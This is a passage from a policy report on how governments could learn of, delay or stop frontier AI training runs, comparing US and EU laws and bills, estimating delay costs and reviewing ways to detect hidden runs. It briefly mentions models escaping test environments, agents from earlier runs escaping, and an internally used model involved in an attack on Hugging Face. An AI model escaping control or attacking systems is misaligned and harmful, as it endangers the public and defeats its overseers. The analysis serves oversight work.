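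A year after the law passed, a group led by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, assessed it in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The group describes the law as a way of producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials are supposed to check the companies' claims. The group calls the law a critical first step but thinks California must strengthen independent testing, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

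Reporting every three months seems slow for the last of these. The reinforcement learning stage in the two-stage version of the example run takes about 12 days. A company whose AI systems designed and ran such stages could complete seven of them between two summaries, and the state might first read about the risks of the first model when the eighth was already in training. If the company gave notice of each large stage, officials would at least know that development had sped up.

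New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, it defines a frontier developer as anyone "training or initiating training" of a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those who only intend to use that many. As in California, a company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the example run.

Being a developer under the Act brings other duties, but not a duty to report each training run. If a model escaped its test environment on day 20 and the event met the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, the company would have to report it within 72 hours, or within 24 if people were in imminent danger. But the company would not have to notify the state before training began or when it began on day 1.

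Large developers must also register with New York's Department of Financial Services, and renew their disclosure statement every two years or when the facts in it materially change. Registration helps officials identify which companies to watch, but is less useful for learning what those companies are about to do.

Suppose a registered company starts the example run on 1 February 2027, finishes on 1 April, and then lets its staff use the model. Its summary of the risks from internal use between April and June would be due on 30 July, four months after training ended. If the company released the model in May, the state could read the public report then. Officials might hear of the run earlier through informal contacts, but the Act would not require anyone to tell them.

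Singer and colleagues describe Illinois's law as inspired by California's, so it probably has the same gap. In Congress, the main bills deal with access to models before release and emergency powers to suspend development, neither of which is much use for learning about a training run in advance.

### From a registry to a safety case

In July 2023, three months before Biden's order, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments could not regulate large models sensibly without knowing which ones existed. They proposed that developers register their models and disclose basic information about them to the government, with protection for commercial secrets. Registration would not mean officials had judged a model safe.

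Such a registry gives a government a standing record, which separate notices do not provide unless somebody collects and compares them. It provides advance notice only if developers must register a model before training it. A developer could open an entry with the planned compute and start date, then add test results and details of the weights' security during development. Cuéllar later helped write the Carnegie report on California's law, which does not centre on such a registry, and he now works at Anthropic.

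Belfield's plan starts with notice, then requires a risk assessment and perhaps approval for each frontier run. He suggests that in the second step, independent assessors could comment on the developer's case, or a market of outside auditors could carry out the assessments. He would make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on taking part, which would give developers a strong reason to cooperate.

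When Belfield wrote in September 2024, Biden's order was in force, so he could treat the first step as already taken. Four months later the order was revoked, which undid that step. A gradual plan lets officials learn from simple notices before they have to judge anything. But each step needs more expertise than the last, and the EPA's experience with new chemicals suggests that a legislature should hire the reviewers before it requires their approval.

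OpenAI has called for something close to Belfield's second step. On 28 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those nuclear plant operators have to make. OpenAI called that an aspiration and conceded that AI models are harder to analyse as rigorously.

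*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for a run would explain how it trains the model to behave as intended, confines it, and monitors its actions. Another employee would then look for flaws in the team's argument and write a dissenting report, which the team would have to answer. Any of the senior reviewers, who include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could veto the run. If nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run would pause automatically.

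This review is more demanding than any law now requires before training, but it is entirely internal. Although oversight bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would see the file, the procedure does not send it to a government. The reviewers work for the company that wants the model, so the vetoes depend on their willingness to use them.

By 18 November OpenAI had put at least part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At the end of that month OpenAI proposed shared limits for the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes a series of thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards worked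 before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI did not set the first threshold or define what would count as passing.

Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company also wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. A legislature could take up both ideas with fairly little effort by requiring the developer to send an authority a copy of the safety case before the run continues. The authority would not need to approve it, but officials would learn what the developer believed about the risks at the time, which would be valuable if something later went wrong.

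### What a notice should reveal

Developers can object that a useful notice would give away trade secrets. The size and date of a planned run would help a competitor guess how good the next model will be and when it will arrive. The model's design and training methods are even more sensitive.

The usual objection to advance notice is that it could expose confidential information. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect business secrets, and the brief notification in the guidelines contains little that a rival could use beyond the size of the run. The public list could do more damage by naming an unannounced model, but the Commission could wait until the model's release to add its name. New York lets developers redact the safety documents they publish, as long as they keep the full versions for five years.

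These replies address the risk from competitors better than the risk from spies. A file describing where every frontier developer keeps its weights and how it protects them would be a tempting target for a foreign intelligence service. An authority could reduce that risk by leaving the security details out of the notice and reading them at the developer's offices. It would then hold only the dates, the planned compute and a contact's name, which would be enough to arrange the visit.

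Keeping the notices confidential also prevents anyone outside the authority from telling whether officials read them. The authority could publish how many notices it received each year, how many arrived before training and how often it asked further questions, without identifying any company.

The work involved in a notice depends almost entirely on how much it contains. A developer has to estimate its compute anyway, so the two items in the EU's notice add very little work. Belfield extends this argument, less convincingly, to the risk assessment. He regards the assessment as a normal part of planning a large run, so sharing it would add no significant burden. But OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of models, and a developer that had been content with a brief internal check would have much more to write. Still, the delay would probably bother frontier developers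 more than the paperwork.

The objection that officials can learn little before training is strongest for pre-training. Even the benchmark forecasts that the Commission requests from developers who dispute the systemic risk label give little information about particular dangerous skills, so a long report at this stage would contain much guesswork.

In the two-stage example, the developer has a model it can test after 52 days of pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's call for safety cases concerns reinforcement learning. A law could therefore require a short notice before pre-training, giving the dates, planned compute and security arrangements, and a fuller notice with test results before each large stage of reinforcement learning.

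The second notice would arrive when the weights were already worth stealing, so it could not replace the first. It would also be incomplete, because reinforcement learning can produce abilities that the earlier model did not show. But officials would be reading about a system that had been tested and was not yet finished.

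## Powers to delay or stop a run

None of the laws compared in the previous section makes a developer wait before training. A legislature could add a standstill, which would delay every notified run for the same fixed time, or an emergency power, which would let officials stop one developer after finding its work dangerous. A standstill can apply before training because it requires no evidence about the particular run, whereas officials will rarely have the evidence they need for an emergency order until there is a model to test.

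Most of the relevant bills in Congress would create an emergency power or require a test before release, but none of the main ones would impose a standstill before training. In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to hold back two finished models without any such law.

### A wait before every run

If a law requires 30 days' notice, a developer that wants to start the example run on 1 March 2027 has to file by 30 January. The notice period starts when the developer files, which it can do as soon as its plan is ready. In Britain's takeover reviews, officials have been slow to accept filings. To avoid this, the law could treat every notice as complete unless officials reject it within, say, five days.

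If officials have not objected by 1 March, the waiting period ends automatically and the developer may begin. Officials could also end the wait early when a plan raises no concerns. American merger officials have agreed to most requests to end a wait early in some years and none in others, so a legislature might want to specify when a developer is entitled to an early start.

Every developer waits the first 30 days whether or not officials suspect a problem, so nobody has to prove anything during that time. The law could let officials extend the wait by another 30 days, until 31 March, if they gave written reasons based on things they can check before training, such as missing information or weak protection for the model weights. Officials would have to show that the shortcoming existed, and could not require the developer to prove that the future model was safe, which nobody could do.

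An appeal against the basic 30-day wait would achieve little, since a court would seldom decide before the wait ended. A quick appeal against an extension or a rejected notice would be more useful to developers. The law could require a decision within ten days and let the run start if there was none by then.

Officials might also ask a developer to suspend the review period, as the EPA does with chemical companies. A developer could refuse more easily than those companies can, because the run could go ahead if officials did nothing.

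### An order against one developer

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, contains the most detailed emergency power. The text published by the US House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce stop or restrict a developer from developing, deploying or internally using a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be present or impending and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would also have to escape control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help somebody make or release a weapon.

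The timetable begins when the Secretary serves a provisional order. He must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip this if the danger is too close. He doesn't need a full written finding at this stage. The table shows the longest timetable before a renewal.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
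| 40 | Last day for a decision, if the developer waited until day 10 to ask |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten this by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on day 1, the Secretary has to decide by day 31. The provisional order then ends within a week of the decision unless he issues a final order.

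If the Secretary fails to decide on the developer's request for a hearing, he can't issue a final order, and the provisional order ends on day 45. He can't serve another provisional order on essentially the same facts. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding, but the number of renewals is unlimited, so a suspension could last for years if the Secretary kept finding the same danger.

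The order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. A developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and should get an answer within 14 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. If the developer challenges a final order in court, the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this test usually give officials some leeway. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

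No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. That may be acceptable when a model is about to cause a disaster, but an official with a weak case could also cause a long delay and then let the order lapse.

The Secretary probably could not use this power before training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the example run does not pass that figure until day 58 of 60. The definition also covers only models made available or used in commerce. The government could reply that a power to suspend "development" would mean little if the model had to be finished first. The developer could answer that development includes further training of an existing model, which the Secretary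 could plainly stop.

The Secretary can more clearly reach some future runs through an order against an existing model. Unless it states otherwise, such an order also covers new models trained substantially on that model's weights or outputs. If the Secretary suspended a model that was producing training data for the example run, the developer could not use that data to get around the order. The developer could still start an unrelated run from scratch.

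Changing the definition to include models that a developer intends to train would close the legal gap, but officials would still have to show that an untrained model posed an imminent danger. They might be able to show this for a reinforcement learning run if agents from the previous run had already escaped. For an ordinary pre-training run, it would be close to impossible, and a standstill period that could be extended if security was weak would be more useful.

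### Two Anthropic models in June 2026

The export-control episode is the closest the United States has come to using a power to suspend AI models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said that access to two of its models stopped on 12 June because of export restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

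CSIS describes the measure as a bar on access by non-US citizens, while The News International does not limit the halt to foreign users. Both could be right, since a company that can't check every user's citizenship may have to block Americans too.

The precise legal basis is unclear because neither account identifies the regulation or the type of order involved. American export rules can apply inside the country because they treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export to that person's home country. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also lets the Commerce Department act quickly. The department can notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of two advanced chips to China. The statute exempts most such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. If the department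 relied on the statute in June, Anthropic would have had much weaker rights than the FRONTIER Act offers.

The episode shows that a government with broad existing powers over technology can hold back a finished model within days. But export controls were designed to govern who receives a technology, so they gave officials no obvious way to stop Anthropic from training its next model with American staff on American computers. Officials would have had to find another law to do that.

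Outsiders also can't judge whether the suspension was justified. The accounts do not describe a published finding of danger, a standard for lifting the restrictions, or what changed by 30 June. The government may have had good reasons that it could not disclose. But ten days before access stopped, Trump had signed an order for voluntary reviews that expressly created no licensing power, so the order gave developers no warning that they might soon need permission for a release.

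Congress might restrict such improvisation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit to the President too, and would let a developer sue over an order that violated it.

But the rule depends on the reason for the order. If officials restricted a model to stop foreign spies from using it, and did not mention an imminent catastrophe, the government could argue that export law still applied. So the June restrictions might have been lawful even under the bill.

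### What the bills would stop

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would delay, test or stop frontier models.

| Proposal | What it would let the government do | Could it stop a run before training? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend development, deployment or internal use | Doubtful, unless the run builds on a suspended model | House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
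| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to halt release or use | Apparently not | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | No | House committee |
| Secure AI Act | Examine a model for 21 days before release | No | Introduced in the Senate |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Test models and bar release by developers that don't cooperate | No | Senate committee |
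| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Yes | In committee |

Anthropic's draft sets almost the same danger threshold as the FRONTIER Act but requires the government to go to a judge before a model is suspended. Reuters, citing Politico, reported on 16 October that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the suspension. No other part of the government could suspend development, deployment or internal use. Baker Botts notes that the recent incidents disclosed by AI companies have not caused harm on the scale the draft requires, though officials could act on a foreseeable risk before the harm occurred.

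A court application can be quick, since federal judges can grant temporary orders within hours. It would also protect against abuse, because the government would have to persuade someone outside the executive branch before delaying the developer. But officials might have to explain a novel technical danger to a judge with no background in AI, and a cautious judge might refuse. Anthropic also has an interest in limiting the government's power to suspend its models, particularly after June.

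The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would apply to systems already on sale. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill would cover a system only if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The example run would pass the cost test, since it costs $144 million at $2 a chip-hour, but a model still in training has brought in no revenue, so the bill would not cover it.

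Under Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. This somewhat resembles a standstill but comes much later. The agency could offer guidance, but the developer could ignore it and still release the model. King & Spalding point out that the bill does not require developers to wait for testing to finish before release or provide a way to settle disputes about the results. The bill also defines covered models by what they can do or could be modified to do, so officials would need a trained model to apply the definition.

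The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to provide weights, code and training data on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers who failed to cooperate could not release their models, even as open source. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to propose a permanent system, possibly with licences, within 360 days, so the bill could eventually lead to controls on training. But LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the bill after 29 September 2025, when it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

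Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal agency to protect the public. The pause would start with the law rather than with a developer's notice, and it has no fixed length. Inaction by Congress would therefore prolong the pause, whereas a regulator's silence during a standstill allows the run to proceed once the waiting period ends. Crowell & Moring also mention reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

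The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these proposals because it involved a model in internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied, since it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The bills about release would have applied too late or not at all. The FRONTIER Act covers cyberattacks by internal models, but the Secretary would still have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He might well have been unable to do so, even though OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to pause some of its training.

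According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte still hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the various AI bills could be ready for a vote in December. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a different version. This version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, while the July bill would have overridden such laws in several areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

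According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Officials might then learn about some training while it is in progress. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency power. Obernolte had not agreed to the rewrite by 1 December.

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Any of these powers would therefore probably need Trump's agreement or substantial Republican support.

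### What a delay would cost

The example run uses 50,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving them idle for 30 days would cost half as much as the computing for the whole run.

50,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2 = $72 million

But a 30-day standstill costs this much only if the developer waits to file until its chips are ready. Developers plan large runs many months ahead, so they can usually file while they are still installing equipment or preparing data.

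| Cause of the delay | Idle days | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Notice filed 30 days before the planned start | 0 | $0 |
| Notice filed 20 days before | 10 | $24 million |
| Notice filed on the planned start date | 30 | $72 million |
| Provisional emergency order | 45 | $108 million |
| Provisional order followed by one full final order | 135 | $324 million |

These are upper estimates, because the developer could use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. If that work were worth half as much as the run, every figure would fall by half. Developers also save copies of the weights as they train, so a run interrupted by an emergency order can resume near where it stopped.

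An extension would be harder to plan for than the basic wait. If officials extended one notice in ten by 30 days, the average cost would be $7.2 million a run, or 5 per cent of the computing bill. Developers might accept that average as a cost of doing business, but each developer whose notice was extended would lose $72 million.

Losing a lead could cost a developer more than idle chips. Suppose a new model earns an extra $10 million a day in profit while it is the best available, and a rival will catch up on the same date whether or not the run is delayed. Starting 30 days late would then cost the developer $300 million, about four times the cost of its idle chips. The $10 million figure is invented, and the $300 million estimate could easily be too high, since a model that launches a month later may still attract most of the same customers.

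Another way to price the lead is by the extra computing needed to make up for the delay. If the compute used in frontier runs doubles every six months, it grows by about 12 per cent in a month. A developer that started a month late would have to enlarge the example run by that much to keep the same position, at an extra cost of about $18 million. This estimate excludes what the developer would lose by reaching customers late, so the true cost probably lies between the two estimates.

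Neither loss occurs if the developer files on time and officials don't extend the wait. Even when a standstill does cause a delay, it affects domestic rivals in the same way. An emergency order applies to one developer while its competitors keep working, so it is much more damaging, and there is a stronger case for requiring evidence before issuing one.

The calculation changes for reinforcement learning, which takes only 12 days in the two-stage example. The developer may want to run several such stages, designing each around the results of the last. In 90 days it could complete seven stages without a standstill, two with a separate 30-day wait before each, or three if it could file for the next stage while the current one was running. A sensible law would therefore let one notice cover a planned series of stages, or use a much shorter wait for later ones.

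### Whether the time is worth having

A one-month standstill before training gives officials time to visit the data centre, ask who can copy the weights, and arrange for specialists to test the model later. Officials could try to do this after notice without a standstill, but the developer might start training before they arrived. A standstill also gives officials a deadline, which makes it easier to notice if they do nothing.

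If officials found a serious weakness, some developers would probably fix it voluntarily. For the others, the law would need to set a security standard and let officials extend the waiting period until the developers met it.

Opponents worry most about developers abroad. The White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, Biometric Update reports. A 30-day standstill before pre-training should hardly affect that competition if developers file early. It could matter for reinforcement learning, where delays would add up over many short stages. The objection is much stronger against an open-ended pause, because foreign developers could keep catching up until Congress created an agency, and American developers would have a strong reason to train elsewhere.

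Officials can also use powers to delay a run for political purposes. A president could press the Secretary of Commerce to stop the work of a developer whose executives the president disliked, or to leave a friendlier company alone. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced how he dealt with one of the chipmaker's customers. The department has said it followed proper procedure.

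The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish every final order, though he could redact sensitive details. But the bill would not require him to publish provisional orders, and the 45 days could be enough to spoil a product launch. Requiring a judge's approval for any order lasting more than a week or two would be a reasonable compromise between this bill and Anthropic's draft.

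Neither proposal does much to prevent favouritism, because both allow officials to act on a danger without requiring them to. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside evaluators would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still decline to suspend the model. Only very large developers would have to hire these evaluators, so the Secretary might hear much less about other developers. A standstill leaves less room for favouritism if it applies to everyone and the law limits early starts.

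Finally, officials may lack the technical knowledge to judge a run. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that person, and could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. Hiring experts would help, though the EPA's backlog shows how long it can take to find and train them. A standstill requires less expertise, because officials who can't assess a model's future abilities can still check a door lock, an access log or a testing plan. If the agency lacks the staff even for those checks, the run starts on time.

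## Finding unreported runs and penalising them

A standstill delays only the developers that give notice. Others can start training at any time, unless the authority can find out about the run another way and impose a penalty large enough to deter them. Few laws have required notice of training, so there are hardly any enforcement cases, and most of the evidence comes from engineering studies, banking and arms control.

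The table lists the main ways to find an unreported run. Apart from the entry on whistleblowers, the last column broadly follows the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data-centre records | Who used how many chips, and when | What the chips computed | Yes, for rented chips |
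| Customer checks | Who is behind an order, and its stated purpose | False statements and split orders | Nearly |
| Chip sales and locations | Who could carry out a large run, and where | Whether they are doing so | Partly |
| Power use | That a large cluster is busy | Whether it is training a model | Roughly |
| Whistleblowers | What the developer knew and intended | Runs that staff keep quiet about | Yes, if the law protects them |
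| Inspections | The equipment, logs and staff at one site | Other sites, and the time between visits | Yes |
| Records made by the chips | How many operations the chips performed | Older chips without a secure meter | No |

### Rented computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power should check their largest customers, as banks do. Before a customer passed a set amount of compute, the provider would verify its identity and owners, ask what the computing was for, and report high-risk cases to the government. The provider would not need to see any code or data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing.

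Such a provider would know that the example run used 72 million chip-hours, but not the utilisation. Those hours amount to 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the chips' top speed. The authority would have to tell providers which utilisation to assume, or the providers' figures would not be comparable with those in developers' notices.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 10²⁶, these would come on days 29 and 47. They could expose a hidden run but would be too late for advance notice. However, customers usually have to negotiate an order this large with the provider's sales staff, so the provider knows about it beforehand. A law could require the provider to report the contract when it signs, and the authority could then look for a matching notice from the developer.

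Some large contracts would have no matching notice for innocent reasons. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total computing may be two to four times what the training itself uses, because it repeats and refines its experiments. Software can help to distinguish these contracts from unreported runs. According to the hardware review, classifiers have picked out AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even without disguise, if 40 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it would find 38 of the runs and wrongly flag 48 other jobs. That accuracy is good enough for deciding whom to question, but not for imposing a fine.

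A developer could also divide a run among several providers. If it split the example run equally among three, each would see about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and none would reach even the 50 per cent warning. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke large deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress made that a crime. Providers could catch split runs by comparing customer lists, though competition law may restrict what rivals can share. It would be simpler for each provider to report to the authority, which could add up the totals.

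Splitting a run is technically harder because chips in different data centres exchange data slowly. The hardware review reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The example model has 50 times as many parameters, and it is unclear whether these methods can scale as frontier models grow. If they can, provider records will become less reliable unless providers in different countries share them.

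### Developers that own their chips

A provider's report is independent evidence only if the developer rents computing power from that provider. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so a report from the data centre would come from the same company that failed to give notice. Egan and Heim leave open whether to extend their scheme to in-house computing. Internal records could help an inspector, but a developer willing to hide a run could falsify them.

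A cloud provider may not be independent of the developer that rents from it. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and have also invested billions of dollars in it, so both would gain if Anthropic got ahead by hiding a run. Penalising providers that fail to report runs would give them a reason to report despite that interest.

When the developer owns the chips, the authority can start with whoever sold them. The hardware review notes that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips as of 2023, which makes a register of chips and their owners feasible. The register would show who had enough chips for a large run, but it would soon be out of date if owners resold chips without reporting the sales.

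Officials may be slow to follow up suspicions about chips, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singapore data-centre company, a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that US Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

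Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The hardware review cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

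Electricity use is hard to hide from the company that supplies it. Assuming each chip in the example needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the cluster draws 70 megawatts. That is about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours a day, more than 450 times the average daily use in training BLOOM, an open model from 2022. But a cluster running climate simulations might use just as much, and the hardware review found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

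The power data would also have to be frequent. Senator Warner's proposed Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would require data centres with a demand of at least 25 megawatts to disclose their electricity use, according to King & Spalding. The bill would cover the example cluster, but existing sites would report only once a year, and an annual total would not show a 60-day run separately.

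### Staff, inspectors and meters on chips

An employee can reveal that the developer knew it should have given notice, which no meter records. Dozens of engineers might know about a run the size of the example, and any one of them could report it. Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards, as American financial regulators do. Those regulators usually pay 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. At 10 per cent, a $600 million fine would bring a reward of $60 million, enough to make up for a lost career, but a $1 million fine would bring only $100,000, which a well-paid engineer might reasonably turn down.

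Employees who report unannounced training runs also need legal protection. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. It doesn't require developers to give notice of a training run, so failing to announce one is not a breach.

Inspectors can follow up a tip by counting chips, reading logs and interviewing staff. The technology for this exists, but inspections take a lot of work and cannot cover every site all the time. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Only a minority contain AI chips, so an authority could list those in its own country and visit some each year. It would need a legal right of entry, because a developer with something to hide would refuse a voluntary visit.

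Secure meters on the chips would largely solve the problem of in-house computing. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. The hardware review cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An authority that started now could not rely on them until the early 2030s at the earliest. Researchers are also in the early stages of developing "proof of training", in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and an inspector repeats short stretches of the training to check that the results match the saved copies.

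### How large a penalty has to be

A developer that cares only about money will hide a run if it gains more from doing so than it expects to lose.

gain from hiding > chance of detection × penalty

A developer's gain from hiding a run depends on what the law requires. Suppose that keeping its plans secret is worth $5 million to the developer. If the law requires a 30-day standstill as well as notice, and the developer has left its filing until the chips are ready, hiding the run also saves the $72 million cost of leaving them idle. If the developer would lose a month's lead over rivals because of the delay, the saving might be $300 million, on the invented figures in the previous section.

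The next table applies these gains to a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion. The EU can fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its turnover, or $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. According to Lori Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would allow up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. PolicyRisk puts the maximum for other violations at $1 million a day. The Secure AI Act sets a minimum of $100,000 a day. For the daily fines, the table assumes that the violation lasts 60 days, as long as the example run.

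| Penalty | Total fine | Detection rate needed if the gain is $5 million | If it is $72 million | If it is $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, maximum | $600 million | 0.8% | 12% | 50% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders, maximum | $600 million | 0.8% | 12% | 50% |
| FRONTIER Act, other violations, maximum | $60 million | 8% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Secure AI Act, minimum | $6 million | 83% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
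| California, maximum | $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

The EU's fine is the only one that already applies to a failure to notify before training, and it applies only when the AI Act requires that notice. The American penalties are for other failures, so their rows show what would happen if a legislature copied them into a notice law. California's maximum would be too small even if the authority caught every hidden run.

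A daily fine grows with the time it takes to find the violation. If the authority found a run after a year and the law counted every day until then, a fine of $1 million a day would reach $365 million. The authority would then need to catch 20 per cent of hidden runs to deter a gain of $72 million. The law should state that the violation continues until the developer files, because a court might otherwise hold that it ended with the run.

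The Secure AI Act's fine would be weaker than the table suggests, because the Attorney General would first have to give the company seven days to comply. That grace period is reasonable for a missed form, but if a notice law copied it, a developer could hide a run until somebody noticed, then file within the week and pay nothing.

Authorities also seldom impose the maximum fine. The heart-valve company Edwards and its seller together paid about 16 per cent of the maximum for avoiding merger notice. At that rate the EU's fine would be $96 million, and the Commission would have to catch 75 per cent of hidden runs to deter a gain of $72 million. No detection method available today could guarantee catching that share of runs by a developer using its own chips.

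Even so, a single fine can have a large effect if companies had assumed nobody would enforce the rule. American regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim report that filings rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. But filing a report cost a bank little, so the example is much better evidence that modest fines can enforce plain notice than that they can enforce a costly standstill.

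### Penalties other than fines

If a developer that was caught also had to keep its model out of use until its lead had disappeared, it would lose what it gained as well as paying the EU's maximum fine. It would then risk $900 million instead of $600 million, so the detection rate needed to deter a gain of $300 million would fall from 50 to 33 per cent.

Losing a market can cost a developer more than a fine. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. If a quarter of the developer's $20 billion turnover came from the EU, three months without those sales would cost it $1.25 billion in revenue. But its European customers would suffer too, so the Commission might hesitate to remove a model over a missing notice.

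The newest US proposals would create similar leverage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. If such a law let the regulator refuse approval because the training run had been hidden, a developer that hid a run might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it couldn't sell. Refusing approval would not affect a model meant only for internal use.

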